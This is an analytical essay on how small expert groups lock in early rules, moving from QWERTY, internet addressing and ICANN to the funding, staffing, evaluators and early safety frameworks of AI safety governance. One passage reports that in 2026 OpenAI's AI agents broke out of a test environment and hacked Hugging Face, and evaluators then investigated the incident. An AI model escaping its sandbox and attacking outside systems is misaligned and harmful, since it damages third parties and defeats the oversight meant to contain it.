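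QWERTY, David's own example, does badly by this standard. He relied on US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival keyboard recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that in 1873 Sholes's layout solved a serious problem, which later went away, about as well as his resources allowed.

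The reply is less convincing for rules than for products. Nobody can patent a regulation and charge people to use it, as Pierson points out, so no company would pay to move everyone to a better one. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior products lacked empirical support in private markets, but acknowledged that less was known about lock-in elsewhere. Puffert objects that people adopting something new often can't foresee how each option will turn out. That may excuse their mistake, but later users still bear its consequences.

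### Choosing 32 bits

The internet's original address format is a good test because a few engineers chose it and almost everyone now depends on it. According to Computerworld, Vint Cerf later explained how he and his colleagues chose it in the 1970s. They wanted at least two networks in each country to allow some competition. They didn't know how many countries there were and guessed 128, which made 256 networks. Numbering those takes 8 bits, or binary digits. They allowed for about 16 million computers on each network, which takes another 24 bits. The total of 32 bits gives 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion.

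Some of Cerf's colleagues wanted 128-bit addresses, which others considered "crazy". Cerf thought he was choosing a format for an experiment, and he expected a production version to follow once the engineers knew how much space they needed. But the experimental version spread before anyone replaced it, partly because Cerf and his colleagues encouraged people outside universities to use it. He now says he and Robert Kahn "messed up" the calculation.

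Few people at the time could have known that 4.3 billion addresses would be too few. In 1982, David Clark of MIT described an internet of no more than 25 active networks and a few hundred computers. He urged engineers to plan for a much larger one and relayed the recommended upper limit of about 1,000 networks, which he thought might mean 25,000 computers. The 32-bit format had room for roughly 170,000 times as many computers.

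Longer addresses would also have made every packet larger. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and its recipient, so 128-bit addresses would have added 24 bytes. That was a burden on slow lines, especially when a packet might contain a single typed character. The colleagues who wanted 128 bits were right about the shortage, but Cerf doesn't explain their reasoning in his recollection, so they may not meet the test of having identified the fault for reasons that held up.

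Leaving the experimental format in place is harder to excuse. When ARPA made its contractors switch to the new internet protocols in 1983, they had to change their software anyway, and only a few hundred computers still had to be converted. A longer address would have been far easier to introduce then than at any later time.

### Thirty years to reach half

The engineers recognised the shortage early. In APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, recalls a 1990 forecast that one important class of addresses would run out in 1994. Better methods of handing out addresses delayed the shortage. By 1994, two years after the revolt over the Kobe plan, the engineers had settled on a successor, IPv6, that changed little except the length of the address. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, as some of Cerf's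 colleagues had wanted. The engineers published a first specification in December 1995 and a fuller one in December 1998.

A computer with only an old address can't communicate directly with one that has only a new address, so a network had to run both systems for as long as some of its customers or the websites they visited still needed the old one. Software developers had little reason to support IPv6 if computers couldn't use it, and computer makers had little reason to add it if internet providers didn't carry it. Providers, in turn, waited for the software and computers. New adopters paid for a second system and got almost nothing that the first didn't already provide.

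Makers of operating systems were eventually the first to support IPv6, but that initially made matters worse. Computers running their systems tried to send IPv6 packets through parts of the internet that handled only IPv4, by wrapping each one inside an IPv4 packet. Connections failed 20 to 30% of the time with one such method and about 40% with another, and some people blamed IPv6 itself for the failures.

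Serious adoption of IPv6 began only after the central stock of old addresses ran out in 2011. Its use rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. Slashdot's *IPv6 Usage Reaches Historic 50% Across Google Services* (2026) reports that half of Google's users worldwide briefly reached its services over IPv6 on 28 March 2026. It also gives two lower measures, 43% of users by APNIC's count and 40% of the traffic handled by Cloudflare, a company that delivers web content.

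Thirty years after the first specification, IPv6 had reached roughly half of the internet's users, and most of them still needed IPv4 as well. In 2024 Huston extended the recent growth in a straight line and found that it would reach 100% in late 2045, though he did not offer this as a serious forecast. Use in the United States had hardly grown since mid-2019.

### Was the delay worth it?

The shortage did less damage than the engineers feared because people learned to share addresses. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address that works only on the home network. When one of them contacts a website, the router substitutes its own public address and records which device should get the reply. An internet provider can do the same for many households at once. A household or provider can start sharing without waiting for anyone else, which made sharing a much easier choice than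 IPv6.

In January 2026 APNIC estimated that about 30 billion connected devices were using about 3 billion public addresses. Companies bought and sold old addresses for about $30 to $40 each in 2024, which is a one-time cost of $3 or $4 per device at ten devices to an address. This rough figure leaves out the cost of the sharing equipment, but it helps explain why so many companies felt no urgency. The price had also stopped rising, so the shortage apparently wasn't getting much worse.

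By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, then, it isn't clear that the delay was an error. Engineers had a better option from the 1990s on, but many companies would have paid to switch and gained little. Huston thinks the slow pace has a deeper cause than short-sightedness, which is that a unique address for every device matters less than it did in 1990. Large companies now keep copies of popular websites near their visitors, and many sites can share one address because browsers ask for them by name.

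The market price leaves out other losses, however. Address sharing works well when the device inside the house starts the connection. If two people are behind shared addresses, their computers usually need an outside server to find each other, which gives more control to the companies that run servers. APNIC notes that services that can't work with shared addresses have fallen out of use on the public internet. Nobody knows what those services, or others that were never built, would have been worth.

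APNIC also expects that address sharing can't accommodate growth forever. The 32-bit format has caused lasting problems, but they seem moderate compared with the benefits of the network that adopted it, and a more cautious design might have spread more slowly.

Engineers also made a mistake in the move to IPv6. Huston recalls that they gave its design a great deal of attention and the transition very little, because they naively expected it to take off as the original protocol had. They were a broad, open group, but they overlooked an economic problem that David and Arthur had described in print several years earlier. An economist might have asked who would pay to go first. But neither paper was about internet addresses, so they don't count as a specific warning that the engineers ignored.

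### Naming the machines

Much the same circle of engineers made the early decisions about names, and they dropped several of those decisions within a few years. Malcic (2016), in *The problem of future users*, studied the papers of the Network Information Center, the California office that kept the directory of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. ARPANET's designers numbered its sites in the order they were connected, so the University of California, Los Angeles, was 1 and the University of Utah was 4. Each site kept its own list of names for the others.

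When an engineer proposed standard names in 1971, Bob Braden, then at UCLA, objected to imposing "systems programmers' midnight decisions on all future Network users". He was describing the general danger later called path dependence, but he was arguing about abbreviations, and Malcic remarks that his own suggestions were no better.

A later scheme required each organisation to name a "responsible person" to approve anyone who wanted access to the network. Many of these people were senior researchers or vice presidents. They forgot to renew their own passwords and then couldn't approve anyone else. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the information center, called the scheme "an administrative nightmare". By the end of 1986 the engineers had given the work to the people who ran the computers. The small community that had introduced the scheme could drop it because only one office and its contacts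 had to change their habits.

The domain name system, which began operating in December 1984, has lasted much longer. It arranges names in a tree, with short endings such as .com and .edu near the top. Whoever runs an ending can let others run the names below it. Someone also has to keep the list of endings, known as the root, at the very top. Malcic argues that by building this hierarchy the engineers created the central powers that ICANN inherited in 1998.

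The hierarchy explains why the internet needed someone to maintain a list, but not why a private corporation in California got the job. Malcic acknowledges that later pressures also mattered, including trademark disputes and demands for competition in selling names. The hierarchy may have lasted because nobody has found a better arrangement. Everyone who types the same name should reach the same site, which requires some agreement on a single list, however people divide the work of maintaining it.

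### Jon Postel's authority

For years, Jon Postel, a computer scientist who began working on ARPANET as a graduate student, largely managed that list. According to Scott Bradner's *IANA* (2016), Postel edited the engineers' technical memos from 1969, began coordinating the numbers that programs used in 1972, and later took on internet addresses and the top of the naming system. By 1984 he and his colleague Joyce Reynolds were doing all of this at the University of Southern California with US government money. They later called the operation the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. *Scott Bradner*, Joho the Blog's notes on one of Bradner's talks, reports that when Bradner wanted addresses for Harvard, he asked Postel, who sent him some.

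The arrangement worked while few people cared about names. In September 1995 the National Science Foundation let Network Solutions charge $100 for two years' registration, when there were about 100,000 .com names. This made the company's monopoly worth millions of dollars a year. Postel had written in March 1994 that new general endings were extremely unlikely, but in May 1996 he proposed 150 of them in the first year alone, to create competition. He could change his mind easily, and companies had no easy way to predict his decisions or appeal against them. In 1997 one company sued him, claiming that he had broken an oral promise to sell it .web.

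Postel's authority depended on other people's trust. Early in 1998 he asked some operators of the thirteen root servers, the machines that hold copies of the list, to take their data from his computer instead of Network Solutions'. They did so for about a week, until he told them to switch back. Critics accused him of trying to hijack the internet, but Postel called it a test. Asked why he hadn't consulted the government, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*) that his office had "never asked them before about anything". In the same interview he wondered who represented the internet's 60 million or so users.

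Postel alone controlled this important list, so the pool of expertise was about as thin as it could be. There is little sign that he used the position for his own benefit, and the engineers mostly trusted him. But a company that thought he had treated it unfairly had no obvious place to complain except a court, and nobody had decided who would replace him.

### ICANN's first board

The US government consulted widely before it handed over the naming system. It received 430 comments on its first questions in 1997 and over 400 on its draft plan the following year. Thousands of people attended meetings on several continents to discuss the new corporation. On 2 October 1998, Postel submitted a proposal that listed nine people for the first board. He died two weeks later. The Commerce Department said on 20 October that it would accept the plan with some changes, and the board held its first meeting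 in private on 26 October.

InternetNews' *Postel's Death Clouds Future of Internet Domain System* reports that Postel had looked for people from several countries who were "above the fray". The International Trademark Association reluctantly supported his plan but complained that none of the nine members had a measurable background in the role of brands in world trade. It feared that technical matters would overshadow trademark owners' concerns. Tom Bliley, chairman of the House commerce committee, asked how the members had been chosen and why the discussions had taken place out of public view.

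The association was probably right that the board lacked that knowledge, but wrong about what would follow. Within about a year, ICANN issued a policy for domain name disputes, and trademark owners went on to win most cases under it. Trademark owners also had a representative on the committee that proposed new domain endings in 1996 and 1997. An organised industry can get its way without a seat on the board. People who had registered a name for a small business or a personal website were much harder to organise, and knowledge of their problems would have been just as useful to the board.

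Postel had difficulty finding neutral board members because, as Ramanna found in accounting, the people with relevant experience usually have a stake. A board could have included both trademark lawyers and people who had defended registrants, but neither group would have been neutral.

Bradner thinks the closed first meeting may have set a pattern, and that people too often saw ICANN as secretive and capricious. He had presented Postel's ideas at a conference that January, so he wasn't hostile to the project. But this is one insider's judgement, and a single closed meeting is weak evidence of path dependence. A board can easily open its meetings at any time. If ICANN's board kept them closed, Pierson's point that people in charge protect their position explains it better than setup costs or coordination do.

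ICANN's rules did change after the US government announced in March 2014 that it would give up its remaining oversight. People who used and ran the system worried that nobody could hold ICANN to account, and spent much of the next two years working out new powers for the wider community, including the power to reject a budget, remove a director or dismiss the whole board. The new rules were ready when the government's contract expired on 30 September 2016.

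### Few authors or many users?

These cases help separate a small pool of experts from the number of people who later depend on its decision:

| Early choice | Who made it | Who had to change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Responsible persons" approve access | A few engineers | One office and its contacts | Dropped by the end of 1986 |
| Kobe plan for a new protocol | A small board | The board, before anyone had adopted it | Defeated the same summer |
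| 32-bit addresses | A few engineers | Networks, device makers and websites worldwide | Replacement reached half of Google's users after thirty years |
| IPv6 with little planning for the switch | A large, open group | Networks, device makers and websites worldwide | Early methods often failed, and the switch is still incomplete |
| ICANN's limited accountability | Postel and a few advisers | One organisation | New powers over the board in 2016 |

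Small groups made both the quickest corrections and one of the slowest. In the two slow cases, many independent users had to change at roughly the same time. Five well-known episodes can't establish a general rule, and the two slow ones concern the same protocol. But the pattern fits the urn, where the first draw matters because many later draws depend on it, regardless of who put in the first two balls.

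A small pool of experts can still make such a mistake more likely. For a long time the internet's designers were almost its only users, and they planned for computers like their own. People from other fields might have asked what would happen if ordinary households connected, although, judging by Clark's figures, even a bold guess would have been too low. But a few people who know each other can also correct a rule quickly, before anyone else relies on it.

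The number of users matters most when the new rule can't work alongside the old one and the first to switch gains nothing. An easy workaround, such as address sharing, reduces the pressure to switch even further. A legislature can order everyone to change on the same day, as ARPA did for its contractors in 1983, but no authority could do that for the whole internet. Legislators have to agree first, though, and people who have invested in the old rule will lobby to keep it.

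A fixed end date can help because someone has to decide whether to continue. Congress delayed the end of US oversight of ICANN, and some members tried to extend the delay, but nobody renewed the contract and it expired in 2016. Cerf's experiment had no end date, so it continued by default.

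## How few people and funders stand behind AI safety governance?

AI safety rules are still easier to change than the internet's addresses, because few people depend on the rules yet. It therefore matters a good deal who writes them and who pays the writers. The field is small but growing quickly, and its funding is more concentrated than its workforce. In 2025 one organisation, Coefficient Giving, supplied roughly 70% of the philanthropic grants in the best public list of funders.

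### Headcount

A rough tally in 2025 counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and 500 did other work, including policy. The numbers came mostly from staff pages and some guesswork. Readers soon found that one organisation appeared twice and that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too low. Earlier versions had missed many people, so the true total was probably higher.

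No comparable count exists for 2026, but training programmes give some idea of the growth. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships in AI safety that year, though some will take jobs elsewhere.

Only some of the more than one thousand people in the field could judge any particular rule, so the field's size is not directly comparable to Ramanna's estimate that a typical accounting question had between five and fifty true experts. A rule about AI and biological weapons, for example, needs advisers who understand both subjects and someone who knows how a government agency would enforce it. Employers also say they struggle to find senior researchers to supervise newcomers. The number of people a legislator would call for advice is probably growing more slowly than the field.

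Many newcomers also learn the subject in the same places. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, reports that four in five of its former participants took jobs in the field, some of them with AI companies or the US government. BlueDot Impact had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, among them staff at the United Nations, the UK's AI institute and major AI companies. Coefficient Giving has funded both. People who take the same course start with the same reading list, though they don't necessarily come to think alike.

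### How many funders is that, really?

80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that all giving to the field in 2017 came to around $9 million. In 2025, Coefficient alone (called Open Philanthropy until that November) gave over $400 million, and it plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, as the guide discloses.

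The largest funder's share is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how many others split the rest. A measure that includes them is the equivalent number of equal funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of all the funders' shares. For example, if one funder provides 60% of the money and four others provide 10% each, the squares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. Dividing one by 0.40 gives 2.5, so the money is as concentrated as if it came from 2.5 equal funders.

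Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grantmaking platform updated on 1 November, has enough figures to do the same for the real field:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
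| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| **Coefficient's share** | 72% | 54% |
| **Equivalent equal funders** | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Both results are approximate, because several of the amounts are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, and using it would raise that year's result to 2.0. The 2026 result depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. Without the foundation, the field has the equivalent of 2.4 equal funders. Moskovitz also pays for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, and moving that money to Coefficient's row lowers the result only slightly, to 2.9.

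For comparison, under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated when it is as concentrated as one split equally among fewer than about 5.6 companies. Charities aren't companies, but a group that Coefficient turns down has few other funders of similar size to try.

The calculation counts sources of money, but the effective number of independent opinions depends on how often advisers make the same errors. People who share a funder could disagree about everything, and ten funders could all rely on the same adviser.

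### Who decides where the money goes

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Moving this fast makes sense to people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, but it gives colleagues less chance to notice a mistake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads some of its decisions more widely by giving about forty people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants.

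In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and said that others could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund, using its own judgement, had already paid for some of that research.

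Politicians care where a policy group gets its money, which gives these groups another reason to want several funders. Coefficient noted that a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and that some such groups may not suit Good Ventures.

New donors diversify AI safety funding less if they all take the same advice. Coefficient Giving's staff advised more than twenty other donors who were giving large amounts to AI safety in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money Coefficient directed from sources other than Good Ventures more than doubled that year. This makes the field less dependent on the couple behind Good Ventures, but Coefficient's grantmakers still influence where much of the new money goes.

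### Coefficient and Anthropic

Coefficient's leaders have close ties to Anthropic, one of the companies whose work its grantees study. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the Coefficient grantmaker who defends small expert groups, was on Anthropic's board until 2024. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, and joined the company in January 2025.

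Moskovitz said in 2023 that any returns on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy, and a spokesman said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient and Good Ventures adopted a default policy of donating any stake they acquire in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their policy grants don't affect their own wealth.

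That is a good answer to the suspicion that Coefficient wants to make money, but it doesn't address the influence of friendship and social ties that Kwak described. Nobody has shown that these ties changed a grant. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Coefficient has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

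### New money from AI companies and governments

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was worth $965 billion and preparing to go public. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's founders and staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would match the total the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

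Hundreds of new donors would greatly increase the equivalent number of funders, but their wealth would rise and fall with the share prices of two companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI valuations would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just when more people wanted it. Unless the donors sold their shares first, they would also have a financial interest in the companies their grantees examine.

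AI safety groups lost a major donor when FTX collapsed in 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nonprofits suffered because they had counted on grants from FTX's charitable fund. Transformer expects Anthropic's donations to turn out differently. FTX was a fraud and Anthropic sells a real product, but the shares behind those donations could still fall in value.

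A few funders are trying to stay independent of the industry. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says that none of its dozen or more donors dominates. Governments also provide money. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a joint programme that offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on making AI more reliable and easier to understand. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million for research, but this combines public money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and the project hasn't published how much each gave.

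### The evaluators and their access

AI companies test their own models, and a handful of outside groups check some of the results. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked for help investigating from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of them. Three people, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. TNW calls the result the closest thing to an independent audit of such an incident. Redwood had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November.

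Outside access has become more regular since then. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and can publish less freely. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

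The comparison with bank examiners makes METR look more independent than it is. A bank examiner works for the government, and a bank can't remove one whose findings it dislikes. METR is working inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* had argued in June 2026 that METR solved one problem by finding a variety of donors, but still depended on companies for access to unreleased models. That dependence gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism. The new publication rights help, since a company that interferes now risks a public dispute, but they also depend on the company's consent.

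METR now has people inside both companies, so a fault in its methods could distort what the public learns about both. OpenAI's other three evaluators reduce that risk because they don't all use the same methods. For example, Apollo tests whether models deceive people, while Goodfire studies the calculations inside models.

Government institutes in Britain, the United States and several other countries also test AI models. Their staff answer to a different employer, which makes the pool less thin. But Berger told Smith that the institutes have had trouble keeping people. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British institute, now leads Resolution, a new research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Many of the institutes' own recruits, according to 80,000 Hours, came from nonprofits and had gained their experience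 in grant-funded programmes.

Published research may get even less outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite one could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. A new paper also can't cite a replication that nobody has done yet, so it would be fairer to count how often other teams later repeated the work.

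### Fellowships in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described another way a funder can influence rules. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays experts to work in government and at think tanks. More than a dozen AI fellows were in place. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

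Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that advised Congress. It gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to a House committee that year, and in September he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million since 2019, almost all of its funding.

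Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would distract lawmakers from existing harms, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that congressional fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't choose fellows for their views on long-term risk and didn't steer them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though they didn't need any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the funder took no active part in selecting or placing fellows. He also said strict rules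 would burden large companies more than small ones. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three allies, and the House Science Committee said their own staff directed their fellows' work.

Both sides agreed that the underlying cause was that Congress had very few people who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that government offices needed their own experts so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and he hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Until then, the kind of ban Stretton wanted would remove a possible conflict of interest, but also some of the few people who could understand a technical proposal.

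"Took over" was too strong, because Congress has not passed a licensing law and President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI. Anthropic's interests and the network's didn't always coincide, since Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a shift in policy, and there was none on licensing. Fellows may have influenced smaller decisions that left no public record.

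Some of the ties have loosened. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, a few months before Muehlhauser left the company's board. By the spring of 2026 there were also about fifteen to twenty fellowships preparing people for AI policy work, and together they may train several hundred people a year. They aren't all independent of each other. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had already considered starting one when a grantmaker at Coefficient suggested it and provided a grant.

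Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and one of the critics, told Politico that the focus on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". Less than three years later, AI agents hacked a company without anyone telling them to. The hack was far less serious than human extinction, but it suggests that the fellows were right to treat loss of control as a practical problem. It doesn't show that Raji was wrong about the harms she thought Congress would neglect.

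### Safety and ethics researchers

Raji's complaint reflects a wider division among researchers. AI safety researchers mostly study how to control very capable systems and prevent disasters, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as discrimination, and who should be held responsible for them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups work together.

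The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and a language model to pick out the 6,442 about safety or ethics. It then mapped who had written together, among people with at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were within either safety or ethics. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about half.

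The division looks smaller when each group is measured separately. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher and the rest were with someone in ethics. For ethics researchers, 68.2% were within their own field. Both shares are lower than the overall 83.1% because a collaboration between the two groups counts once in the overall total but lowers the rate for each group. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

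However, just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%. If a few of these people changed jobs or subjects, the two groups would have much less contact.

This is good evidence that the two groups are separate, but not that either group makes shared mistakes, since co-authors can disagree and people who never meet can make the same error. Measuring shared error would require questions with known answers, like those Cooke used for expert panels. Forecasts about AI would be suitable, because many are for specific dates, some of which have passed.

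For a government, the more likely danger is that its advisers leave something out. An official who consults only safety researchers may hear a lot about dangerous capabilities and little about discrimination, even if every adviser is right about their own subject. The study covers only conference papers, so it can't show who advises governments or how closely those advisers are connected.

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the safety community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and in risks to humanity's survival had merged into what Haas would call an epistemic community. Recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced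 each other, because the same network attracted newcomers, taught them which questions mattered and rewarded their answers.

80,000 Hours fits this description. Coefficient funds it to help people find useful careers, and its guide recommends becoming a grantmaker, drawing on interviews with Coefficient's staff. It is open about this, and the advice may well be good. But a reader who follows it will learn what counts as a good project from people who already agree on the answer. Ahmed and colleagues chose activities at the centre of the community, so their account doesn't show how far the same habits extend to company engineers, civil servants or university researchers elsewhere.

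### Disagreement inside the field

AI safety has many public quarrels, more than a field would have if everyone in it thought alike. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, repeat other critics' description of the field as a "near-monoculture", but they also describe deep disagreements. Some people in the field think Anthropic and OpenAI make AI safer because they take the risks more seriously than their rivals, while others think these companies have done more than anyone to speed up a dangerous race. Some want to halt the development of more powerful systems until researchers know how to control them, while others hope to use advanced models to do the safety research.

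The funders' decisions are also in dispute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work. Critics inside the field say the grant helped OpenAI grow and so brought the danger closer. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach. Campos and Schiff think such arguments are hard to settle because the feared catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can check which grants made it less likely. Campos is also a participant in these arguments, as the founder of an organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices.

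The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on a much wider group. The first edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts. The second, published in February 2026, had more than 100 authors and the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. One funder or company would struggle to influence so many authors from different countries. But the report summarises research and doesn't recommend policies, so smaller groups still turn the evidence into rules. The authors also rely on many of the same published studies, including tests that only a few organisations have the access to run.

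Most people in AI safety believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree mostly about what to do. They may be right about the danger, but arguing over whether to pause AI doesn't test that belief. Similarly, the geneticists of 1956 could disagree enormously about the damage from radiation without questioning their shared assumption that damage rises in proportion to dose. People who do question whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or who think other harms should come first, tend to work in different departments and publish with different colleagues, so a government that wants to hear from them usually has to invite them separately.

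## Do AI's first safety rules show the same errors?

Two ideas from this small field have become law since 2023. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's written plan for adding safeguards as its models grow more dangerous. The other is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal rules apply to a model. Most of their effects haven't appeared yet, but the drafts, the early objections and many of the changes are public.

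### How a company policy became law

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled the policy's levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the day, which might describe parts of a biological weapon but gave people little they couldn't find with a search engine. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left level 4 undefined. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause training if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

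The idea came from the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals. A week after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out five parts of a good policy: the abilities that would make a model too dangerous, the safeguards needed to contain them, tests that would give early warning, a plan to pause if the safeguards fell behind, and a way for outsiders to check that the company followed its policy. METR thanked Paul Christiano for much of the thinking and Holden Karnofsky for help with the wording. Karnofsky later led work on the third version of Anthropic's policy. A few people shaped both the general proposal and its best-known example.

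METR designed these policies for companies rather than legislators, and described them as a first step that worried companies could take by themselves. After readers complained in October 2023, it sharpened its warning that the policies were no substitute for regulation. But it hoped companies would work out details that regulators could use later, and it expected outsiders to want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

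OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised governments that they would publish one by February 2025. The Seoul commitments kept the link between dangerous abilities and stronger safeguards, and added a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep its risks below a limit set in advance. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, and more than half of the frameworks had appeared in 2025. A public promise with a deadline seems to have led more companies to publish frameworks than Anthropic's example did.

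The European Union then made company frameworks a way to comply with its AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce the worst risks from their most powerful models. It did so through a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must write a framework, decide beforehand how much risk they will accept and usually let outside evaluators test the model. The code also covers large-scale manipulation of people, which few company frameworks did. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show that it complies in some other way.

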